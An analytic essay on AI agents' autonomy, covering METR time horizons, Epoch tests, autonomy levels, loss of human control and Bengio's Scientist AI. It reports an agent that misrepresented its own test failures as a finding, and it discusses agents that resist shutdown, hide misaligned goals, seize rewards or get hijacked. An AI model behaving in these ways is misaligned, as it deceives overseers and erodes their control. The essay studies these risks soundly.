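Gwern's second argument is that making choices improves a system's thinking as well as its actions. A neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) can do better if it chooses which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard problem, and what to look up in a memory or a search engine.

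The gains can be especially large when a system chooses what to try next. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it fixes all its tests in advance, it needs about 1,000. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 500 and go lower or higher depending on whether the material fails. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough. Gwern cites similar theoretical results for machine learning, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε on a simple problem is proportional to 1/ε when they are chosen at random, but only to log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

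AlphaGo, the Go program, is a well-known practical example. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always behave like a tool by giving answers and doing nothing else. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. It also compares only performance, leaving out any damage the agent does while it learns.

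The examples support a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws. When AlphaGo plays against itself or a network selects which part of a photograph to examine, nothing outside the computer changes. Advocates of tool AI can accept these gains and still object to letting a system spend money or delete files. Gwern's case for real-world action is strongest where a system has to act to learn. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so it needs to try its best guess and improve on it.

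### Competition and the automation of research

Gwern expects the pressure to use agents to persist even if regulation and fear of disasters slow their adoption. Companies and armed forces that use agents can outpace those that don't, and some will choose to use them regardless of what others prefer. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its growing drone programme, and Gwern cites signs that their oversight was becoming a formality.

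Competition can also weaken safeguards. Shavit and colleagues discuss using a second AI system to monitor an agent. If the monitor is the same model and reads everything the agent writes, it may double the computing cost. A company that skips monitoring can undercut one that doesn't, so even companies that value it may cut back.

Developers also openly aim for autonomy. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, do research, and install and test software. The company was founded to build artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

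Competition explains why developers build agents, but it doesn't show that the rest of us should want them to. If every company drops the same check to keep up, none of them gains an advantage and the public bears the extra risk.

Businesses may also be slower to adopt agents than this suggests. The economist Kevin Bryan agrees in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025) that agents can affect far more of the economy than chatbots, partly because they need people less often. But he expects the benefits to lag behind the technology, perhaps by many years. An employee can start using a chatbot on her own, whereas a company that wants an agent to negotiate its purchases has to change its procedures and find suppliers willing to deal with the agent. Bryan also asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more possibilities than anyone could understand.

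He compares agents to electricity and the petrol engine in 1885. A farmer then could have predicted electric light in the kitchen and a quicker drive to market. Tractors and electric water pumps mattered much more, but they depended on new implements, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids. Thirty years later, many farmers were still waiting for these benefits.

AI companies have an additional reason to delegate because agents can help with AI research itself. If agents speed up the work that produces better models, those models can speed it up further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this at Anthropic with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, most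 likely in large part because AI is helping with the research.

Outsiders can't check this very well. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The redactions do suggest that Anthropic considers its methods valuable to competitors.

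### How much agents can do alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do by themselves is the time horizon, introduced by Kwa and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers could estimate the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent may finish them much sooner.

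In March 2025, the best horizon was about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

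The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out in early 2026, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were too few very long tasks for a more precise estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

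Equal proportional increases in task length do not always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

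For someone deciding what to delegate, the 50% success rate matters at least as much as the hours. A user who gives agents ten tasks right at their time horizon should expect about five failures. A 50% success rate may be acceptable for one task at a time, but it is far below the 83% she needed to manage ten in a day. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, which is necessarily shorter.

### Where delegation falls short

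For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on them alone to judge that output.

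*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure in an earlier pilot experiment with older models. GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, but it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed that finding.

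The best average in that round was 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. But they did remove one task, making a basic chart, from the test. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one in one try, so Epoch now partly automates this.

Results from inside the AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's (2026) estimates of METR's 80% horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's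 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America describes one that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

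### Which tasks suit delegation

Agents seem to do best on work whose results are easy to check. A good explanation is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which requires some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can run tests on a program or check a proof millions of times, but it can't easily determine whether a research direction was wise. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It cautioned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speed-up.

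Delegation also saves more time when the result is quick to check. In the example with the 480-minute task, reviewing the result took 30 minutes, and the agent had to succeed only 8% of the time to break even. If a proper review took 400 minutes instead, because the reviewer had to repeat most of the analysis, the agent would have to succeed more than 85% of the time, and even a perfect one would save her only 70 minutes. It therefore makes sense to delegate a bug fix in well-tested code, but not a strategy report whose mistakes will come to light in two years, unless the reader would be satisfied with a rough draft.

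How much effort checking takes depends on who does it. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to get what she wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at the intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

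Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who has never used Python can say which rules a script must enforce and notice when it gets the end of the month wrong. So agents let people do work beyond their skills, as Shavit and colleagues hoped, but mainly when they understand the problem well enough to judge the answer. The evidence is limited because Claude rated the sessions from transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. Experts may also express their satisfaction more clearly.

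Even a quick check has to happen early enough to prevent harm. Anyone can confirm in seconds that an agent paid the wrong supplier, but the payment has already been made by then.

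## The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers accept that agents save time but still want to rule out the most autonomous ones. A widely cited statement of this view is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli published in February 2025. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and makes software for building agents. They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They do not object to what they call semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

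### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model determines what the program around it does. The last column of this table applies their levels to a program that handles a shop's emails.

| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text that has no effect on the program's course | People control everything | It summarises each email for the staff |
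| Router | Picks between paths that a programmer wrote | People decide how each function works, the system when it runs | It sends complaints down one path and orders down another |
| Tool call | Picks a function and its inputs | People decide what the functions do, the system how to use them | It looks up the order a customer mentions |
| Multi-step agent | Picks each next step and decides when to stop | People decide which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how | It looks up the order, checks the delivery, issues a refund and stops |
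| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system controls everything | It writes and runs a program that searches all past orders for the same fault |

"People" here mainly means the developer. An earlier version of the argument, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), says so explicitly. It also leaves the developer slightly more control at the top level, where she still defines the system's high-level functions.

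The last step matters most to Mitchell and colleagues. Up to the fourth level, a developer can limit what an agent does by limiting the functions she gives it. If the shop's agent has no function for changing prices, it can't change them. An agent that writes its own code might create the missing function and introduce a security hole the developer didn't anticipate.

### What happens to safety, privacy and efficiency

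Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and how they help or harm people from research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified 14 recurring values, including accuracy, privacy and trust, and reasoned about how more autonomy would affect each.

They found three patterns, which can overlap. Some risks are inherent in the underlying model, so they exist at every level of autonomy. For instance, language models make false statements that sound right, and even a simple processor will pass these on. Other risks grow with autonomy. A false statement can lead a tool-calling system to pick the wrong tool, and a multi-step agent may then build further errors on the first. For a third group of values, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks.

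**Safety** gets worse with autonomy, in their view, even though robots could spare people from dangerous work such as defusing bombs. Guardrails cover the dangers people thought of in advance, but an agent can keep finding new ways to do things. Actions that are harmless on their own may do damage together. An agent that operates a computer through the screen, as a person would, can also delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off any alarm.

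Mitchell and colleagues are most worried about safety because one failure can lead to others. If an outsider hijacks an agent and makes it leak confidential information, the attacker can use it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to choose the next victims.

**Privacy** also gets worse. To arrange someone's week, an agent may need her calendar, contacts and messages, which together reveal much more than any one of them alone. They also include information about other people, who never agreed to share it. Users tend to give up data for convenience, especially once they trust the agent.

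**Efficiency** can improve or worsen as an agent becomes more autonomous. An accurate agent gets more done, but an inaccurate one makes errors that take time to find and fix. An agent with a low enough success rate takes up more time than it saves.

### An argument rather than a measurement

This is a useful list of possible harms, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often they occur or compare agents at different levels of autonomy. Their ratings are judgements, and some differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they rate humanlikeness as a risk that grows with autonomy, but in the appendix they rate it as one that may or may not grow. They do the reverse for equity.

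Some of the ratings are also circular. The appendix describes the fully autonomous agent as having unrestricted access to data, which would obviously be bad for privacy. But an agent can write and run code without access to private data.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reads the paper as claiming that risks increase "monotonically" with autonomy, meaning that they never fall as autonomy rises. This is almost certainly true of the worst possible outcome, because an agent with fewer restrictions can do everything that a more restricted one can. But we can't infer the expected harm from the worst case alone, because it also depends on how likely each outcome is.

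Giving up human control can reduce expected harm, because people make mistakes too. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 task out of 100. A supervisor prevents half of those harms but spoils 1 good task in 50 by stepping in when she shouldn't. Harm then rises to about 2.5 tasks out of 100. If she spoils only 1 good task in 500, it falls to about 0.7, and her supervision is worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that human bias and error can sometimes amplify the risks of a supervised system.

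Systems with little autonomy also have risks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which the kind of risk, as well as the amount, changes with the level of autonomy. People may rely too much on AI at the lowest of the five levels, where it is only a tool, while mass job losses become a danger at the fourth.

A direct test would keep the model and task the same, vary the autonomy and count the harms. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) comes fairly close. An agent wrote messages for participants, who had to approve or edit every message in one condition. In another, the agent required their input only when a message might violate their privacy, and in a third it sent everything while they watched. However, the study measured how worried participants were and how much they trusted the agent, which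 may have little to do with how much private information it would really leak.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* cites research by Diebel and colleagues in which people saw decisions fully delegated to AI as less fair than decisions in which a human took part. This perceived unfairness reduced their trust in the official responsible. A government office that fully automated its decisions might therefore lose public trust even if the decisions were as good as before.

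### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

The paper is also unclear about which agents it opposes. To classify an agent as fully autonomous, its table of autonomy levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Its introduction also requires the code to go beyond predefined constraints, which excludes most of the systems the table includes.

The table's top level includes ordinary coding agents. The agent that repaired auth.ts belongs there because it wrote new code and then ran it to see if the tests passed. It belongs there even in manual mode, where the programmer approved every edit and command, although the table describes systems at that level as solely in control.

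Hugging Face's own software is also at the top level. The default agent in smolagents, the company's free toolkit for building agents, acts by writing short Python programs, according to *Building Agents That Use Code*. Hugging Face's *Agents* explains that these programs run either directly on the user's computer, which is potentially insecure, or in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what they can affect.

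An agent that stays inside its sandbox is not fully autonomous under the definition in the introduction, because it works within limits that somebody set. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Whether they exist depends on the definition, since under another one Hugging Face's default product is fully autonomous.

The table can also rank a dangerous agent below a safer one. Suppose the shop's agent can use only ready-made functions, but one of them pays refunds from the company's bank account and nobody checks the payments. This is a fourth-level system. An agent that writes and runs code in an empty sandbox is one level higher, though it can do far less damage. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but their levels measure who controls the program, and much of the danger depends on what the program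 can access.

The paper's claim to find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents also depends on the definition. If the term includes ordinary coding agents, the claim is wrong, since much of their usefulness comes from checking code by running it. The paper's own appendix lists benefits at the top level of autonomy, such as the complete automation of complex processes. The claim is much more plausible for agents that go beyond their developers' limits, because a developer who wants an agent to do more can widen the limits herself.

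The conclusion is easier to accept on the narrow definition, but few developers would openly disagree with it. Putting it into practice is hard, because a company that promises not to build an agent that exceeds its limits can keep that promise only if it can tell whether a given agent would exceed them. Mitchell and colleagues ask for new methods to verify this.

### Semi-autonomy as the aim

Mitchell and colleagues expect semi-autonomous agents to have a better balance of benefits and risks than fully autonomous ones. How good that balance is depends on the agents' degree of autonomy, the complexity of their tasks and what the people involved do. The paper calls for clear boundaries and reliable ways for people to override an agent when it goes wrong. Mitchell and Ghosh returned to the role of people in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), written with Passi.

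Semi-autonomous is a broad category that could include everything from a router to a sandboxed coding agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more specific. It states that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and instead recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. It also recommends that developers use an agent's performance data to decide when to relax these requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

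An agent could keep earning autonomy indefinitely under such a scheme, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want a permanent limit. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) criticises an "autonomy-first" mindset that treats less human involvement as better in itself, but it is closer to the Singapore position. It objects to putting fully autonomous agents into complex real-world settings at the current stage of development, so better agents could eventually resolve the objection.

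#### Replies to the other side

Most research and marketing does not distinguish between levels of agent, and one view opposing Mitchell and colleagues is that there is no need to. They reply that failing to distinguish them has caused confusion about what an agent is, and that naming the top level lets people see that it is especially problematic.

Supporters of full autonomy think it could help us understand human intelligence and make up for human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should always keep some control over artificial general intelligence if anyone develops it.

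In that answer, they state their position more than they defend it. A supporter of full autonomy could agree that control makes a system safer and still think the added safety isn't worth delaying a cure or putting a company behind its rivals. They don't estimate how large those losses would be. Nor do they address Gwern's argument that competition will force people to give up control even if most of them would prefer to keep it.

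*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should be able to send their own agents across the web, instead of having to use whatever agent each large platform allows. It accepts that the concerns about fraud, hijacking and accountability are genuine. But the agents it proposes would act within a scope set by their users, carry verified credentials and have a duty to serve their users' interests. Such agents would probably be semi-autonomous by the definition in Mitchell and colleagues' introduction, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

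#### The false alarm of June 1980

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the danger with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

The paper's date is right, although the UPI (2019) article it cites places the 2,000 missiles in November 1979, when a simulated attack got into the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported in a memo to President Carter that a display on 3 June 1980 showed 2 missiles, then 200 and finally 2,020 (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). The screens in 1979 had shown 1,400, according to the National Security Archive. The mix-up may stem from a phone call that woke Carter's national security adviser, which UPI places in 1979 and Kimball (2019), writing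 for the Arms Control Association, places on 3 June 1980.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused the 1980 alarm by putting 2s into a message that should have contained only zeros. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. But radars and satellites showed nothing, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, and the alert ended about half an hour later. Engineers then installed an automatic safeguard, but it failed when the same fault recurred three days later, and people had to catch the error again.

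The episode is good evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of agents. The faulty computer only passed on information, and people decided to start the engines. The officers also had independent sensors and enough time to check them, while a person approving an agent's next command may have neither.

### Harms that build up slowly

Even if people control each agent well, many small decisions can add up to harm. Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic when it affects society as a whole, and delayed when it appears some time after its cause. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. A landlord who checked one suggested rent might well have found it reasonable, because the harm would be visible only across the rents paid by thousands of tenants.

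Their other example is social media. Using reinforcement learning to train a recommendation system to keep people engaged over months or years gives the system an incentive to change what users want or believe, because some users are easier to keep engaged than others. YouTube and Facebook already use reinforcement learning for recommendations. Chan and colleagues admit that the evidence on many of social media's suspected harms is mixed, but they think its scale justifies caution.

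They also worry about collective self-government, a community's ability to decide together how to run its affairs. A country might hand a whole function such as tax policy to an AI system, or many groups might each delegate a little more without much reason to worry about the overall effect. Even if the system set taxes well, the community would lose some of that ability. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that citizens need to know why those in power decide as they do, or their consent loses its moral force. Explaining one decision by an agent is already difficult, and explaining a plan that unfolds over years is harder.

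Alternatively, power could become concentrated among a few people. Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" for the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who already benefit from controlling widely used algorithms. Large companies are best placed to build more agentic systems because these require so much computing power and data. If such systems can run a business or help set economic policy, the companies' influence will extend to those areas. Whether everyone loses power or this group gains it presumably depends on how well the companies can control their systems.

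Chan and colleagues anticipate the objection that such predictions make the outcome sound inevitable and so excuse developers from responsibility. They insist that handing over power would be a collective human choice. A society could, for example, keep systems above a certain degree of agency out of energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. It could also require a regulator's approval before anyone deploys an algorithm, as the United States does for drugs. These measures restrict where people may use agents, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want to stop some agents from being built.

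Anderson, Bengio and colleagues similarly treat failures of social and political institutions as a separate class of risk, which work on the reliability of individual models does not address.

### Losing control without a turning point

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the gradual loss of human control measurable. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and use "agency" to mean people's capacity to shape outcomes.

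Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to this committee as AI takes over some of its work.

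| Who votes | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10, of three members each | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after automation removes two seats | 3, of two members each | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10, of three members each | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10, of three members each | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. The third and fourth show AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the group that decides. By the last row, the two people need an AI system's vote to settle anything, and the three AI systems can decide everything on their own.

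The remaining mechanism, agenda control, is harder to see. Suppose the committee awards grants and all five members are still human, but an AI system cuts 200 applications to a shortlist of three. The humans still cast every vote, but nobody can win a grant unless the AI system shortlists them, so every coalition that can award a grant now includes the system. The members may never learn what was in the other 197 applications.

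Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who is in them. They also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Reaching that state does not by itself show that AI has taken over, because a human dictator would also satisfy the condition, as would a human committee that can act only unanimously. Anyone using these measures to monitor AI therefore needs to examine who is in the coalition.

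In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control. It might feel like a relief, as decisions seemed to get easier. Each decision to delegate could make sense, but millions of them could add up to a world in which no human really decides anything. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. People might also override a system less often because its advice has improved, so these signs need careful interpretation.

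The loss of human control might be permanent for several reasons. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back. People might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and regular checks on whether organisations could still return to human decision-making.

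Their model describes how people could lose control, but it doesn't establish how much they have already lost. Individuals can also gain agency in the meantime. Boudreaux says AI lets him build apps and simulations he never thought he could make, though he writes down his own ideas before asking a model because he worries he will accept whatever it gives him.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model the loss of skills in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People add to the shared knowledge when they make the effort to learn. An agent that gives them good answers reduces their reason to do so, and shared knowledge shrinks even as each person benefits from the answers. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, modestly accurate AI can leave people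 better off in this model, but with very accurate agentic AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. There can also be a tipping point, a level below which the community can't sustain its general knowledge.

This result would weaken the argument that agents should get more autonomy once they are reliable enough, because in the model the most accurate agents do the most damage to shared knowledge. The result is theoretical, though, and real people may find other reasons to keep learning.

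## The case for capable AI that does not act on its own

Mitchell and colleagues would let AI systems act as long as people keep some control over them. Supporters of tool AI doubt that the most capable systems need to act at all. Much of what people want from AI is information, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or the design of a new drug, and a system can supply that without being able to act on it.

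### Tools and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, his assessment of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He complained that the institute's warnings assumed an AI that acts, whereas Google Maps only compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent system could work the same way, by calculating which action would best serve some purpose and showing a person the action, the reasons for it and its likely side effects. If the person had stated the purpose badly, they would see a strange suggestion and could discard it.

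In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do any task people wanted, including AI research, without containing a single system that pursues long-term goals in the world. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a service may take actions, but only for a task that has an end. Drexler expected people to build some agents as well, and argued only that they could have general-purpose abilities without a general-purpose agent.

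### Why goals and the power to act are dangerous together

The most developed version of this position comes from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the worst dangers of AI to agency, which they divide into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

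- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have none.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no stake in whether it does.

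They claim that an AI system needs all three to become dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

The case for AI that does not act on its own starts from the observation that staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal. An agent that somebody has switched off can't deliver parcels or cure diseases. Acquiring money, computing power and influence also helps with almost any goal. A capable agent could therefore come into conflict with people because they might stop it, even if it bore them no malice.

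It is hard to give an agent a harmless goal. Bengio and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a nail factory that made huge quantities of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and a few enormous ones when the quota was changed to weight. They expect this problem to get worse as AI systems improve, because a better optimiser more easily finds ways to meet a stated goal without doing what was intended. Even if the goal is stated perfectly, the system may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in every test. An agent whose goals differ from its makers' also has a reason to hide the difference while they can still shut it down.

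To them, both main training methods seem to lead in this direction. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a system that could seize control of its own reward would score highest by doing so and then protecting that control. Training a model to imitate human writing avoids explicit rewards, but people have goals, want to stay alive and sometimes lie, and the model learns to write as they do.

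The argument is strongest for a general-purpose agent that can plan years ahead. A coding agent that repairs one file and stops has little to gain from staying switched on. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this, since they think narrow agents with limited abilities might be safe enough to operate. They appeal to the precautionary principle rather than estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is.

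### A system that answers with probabilities

Their alternative, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals and only answer questions. It has two parts. A *world model* produces causal theories to explain its data. An *inference machine* estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct.

Both parts approximate Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical way to weigh theories against evidence. Each theory T gets a weight P(T | data) proportional to

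P(data | T) × P(T).

The first factor is how likely the data would be if the theory were true. The second is how plausible the theory was beforehand, and it falls exponentially with the theory's length: in the usual form, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its weight. The machine then averages over all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data).

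This average is also how the system would check an agent's proposed actions. Suppose that an agent wants to delete a folder called "old_backups", and that two theories fit the available evidence equally well. According to one, the folder holds spare copies, and deleting it would do harm with probability 0.01. According to the other, it holds the only copy of some customer records, and the probability is 0.9. If the first theory is two bits shorter, it gets four times the weight, 0.8 against 0.2, and the overall probability of harm is

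0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188.

A company that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would block this deletion. If the system had relied only on the likelier theory, it would have reported a 1% chance, and the company would have allowed the deletion. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not discourage relying on a single theory, because a model that uses only one good explanation scores as well as a model that considers several.

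Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. The correct answer is unique, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues see this as an important advantage over agents, which they expect to become more dangerous with more computing power. But researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories about particular fields, and it is unclear how well the methods will scale.

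The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find ways around it. That could make it expensive to run.

### Where the project stands in 2026

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build Scientist AI. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine essay from November 2026. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD $300 million (about US$216 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI's first use will be as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

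The main public result so far is a mathematical argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, without accidentally giving it goals.

One step is to relabel the training data. If a company's brochure calls a drug safe, the relabeled data records only that the company *wrote* this. "The drug is safe" becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. A model that learned to continue the brochure would learn what the company wants readers to believe.

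The other step is a rule called consequence invariance, which forbids developers from rewarding a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If the developers of a system that forecasts bank runs kept whichever version's published forecasts turned out to be most accurate, they might select one that frightened customers into withdrawing their money. Under the rule, they can score the system only against a fixed set of data.

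The central theorem then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards such a pattern. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't supply either number. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

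The safety case covers only hidden goals within the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or inputs designed to mislead the system. It sets requirements for relabelling the data but doesn't provide a finished method. The guardrail can detect only the dangers that its data reveal, so an honest predictor could approve a disastrous action if the data contained no sign of the danger.

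The guarantee also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, although LawZero says it is currently researching them. It plans to put any necessary agency into separate code that people can inspect, and to have the predictor block that code's riskier actions. Scientist AI began as an alternative to agents but has partly become a plan for safer ones. LawZero now describes it as a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator.

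### When the best plan is to use an agent

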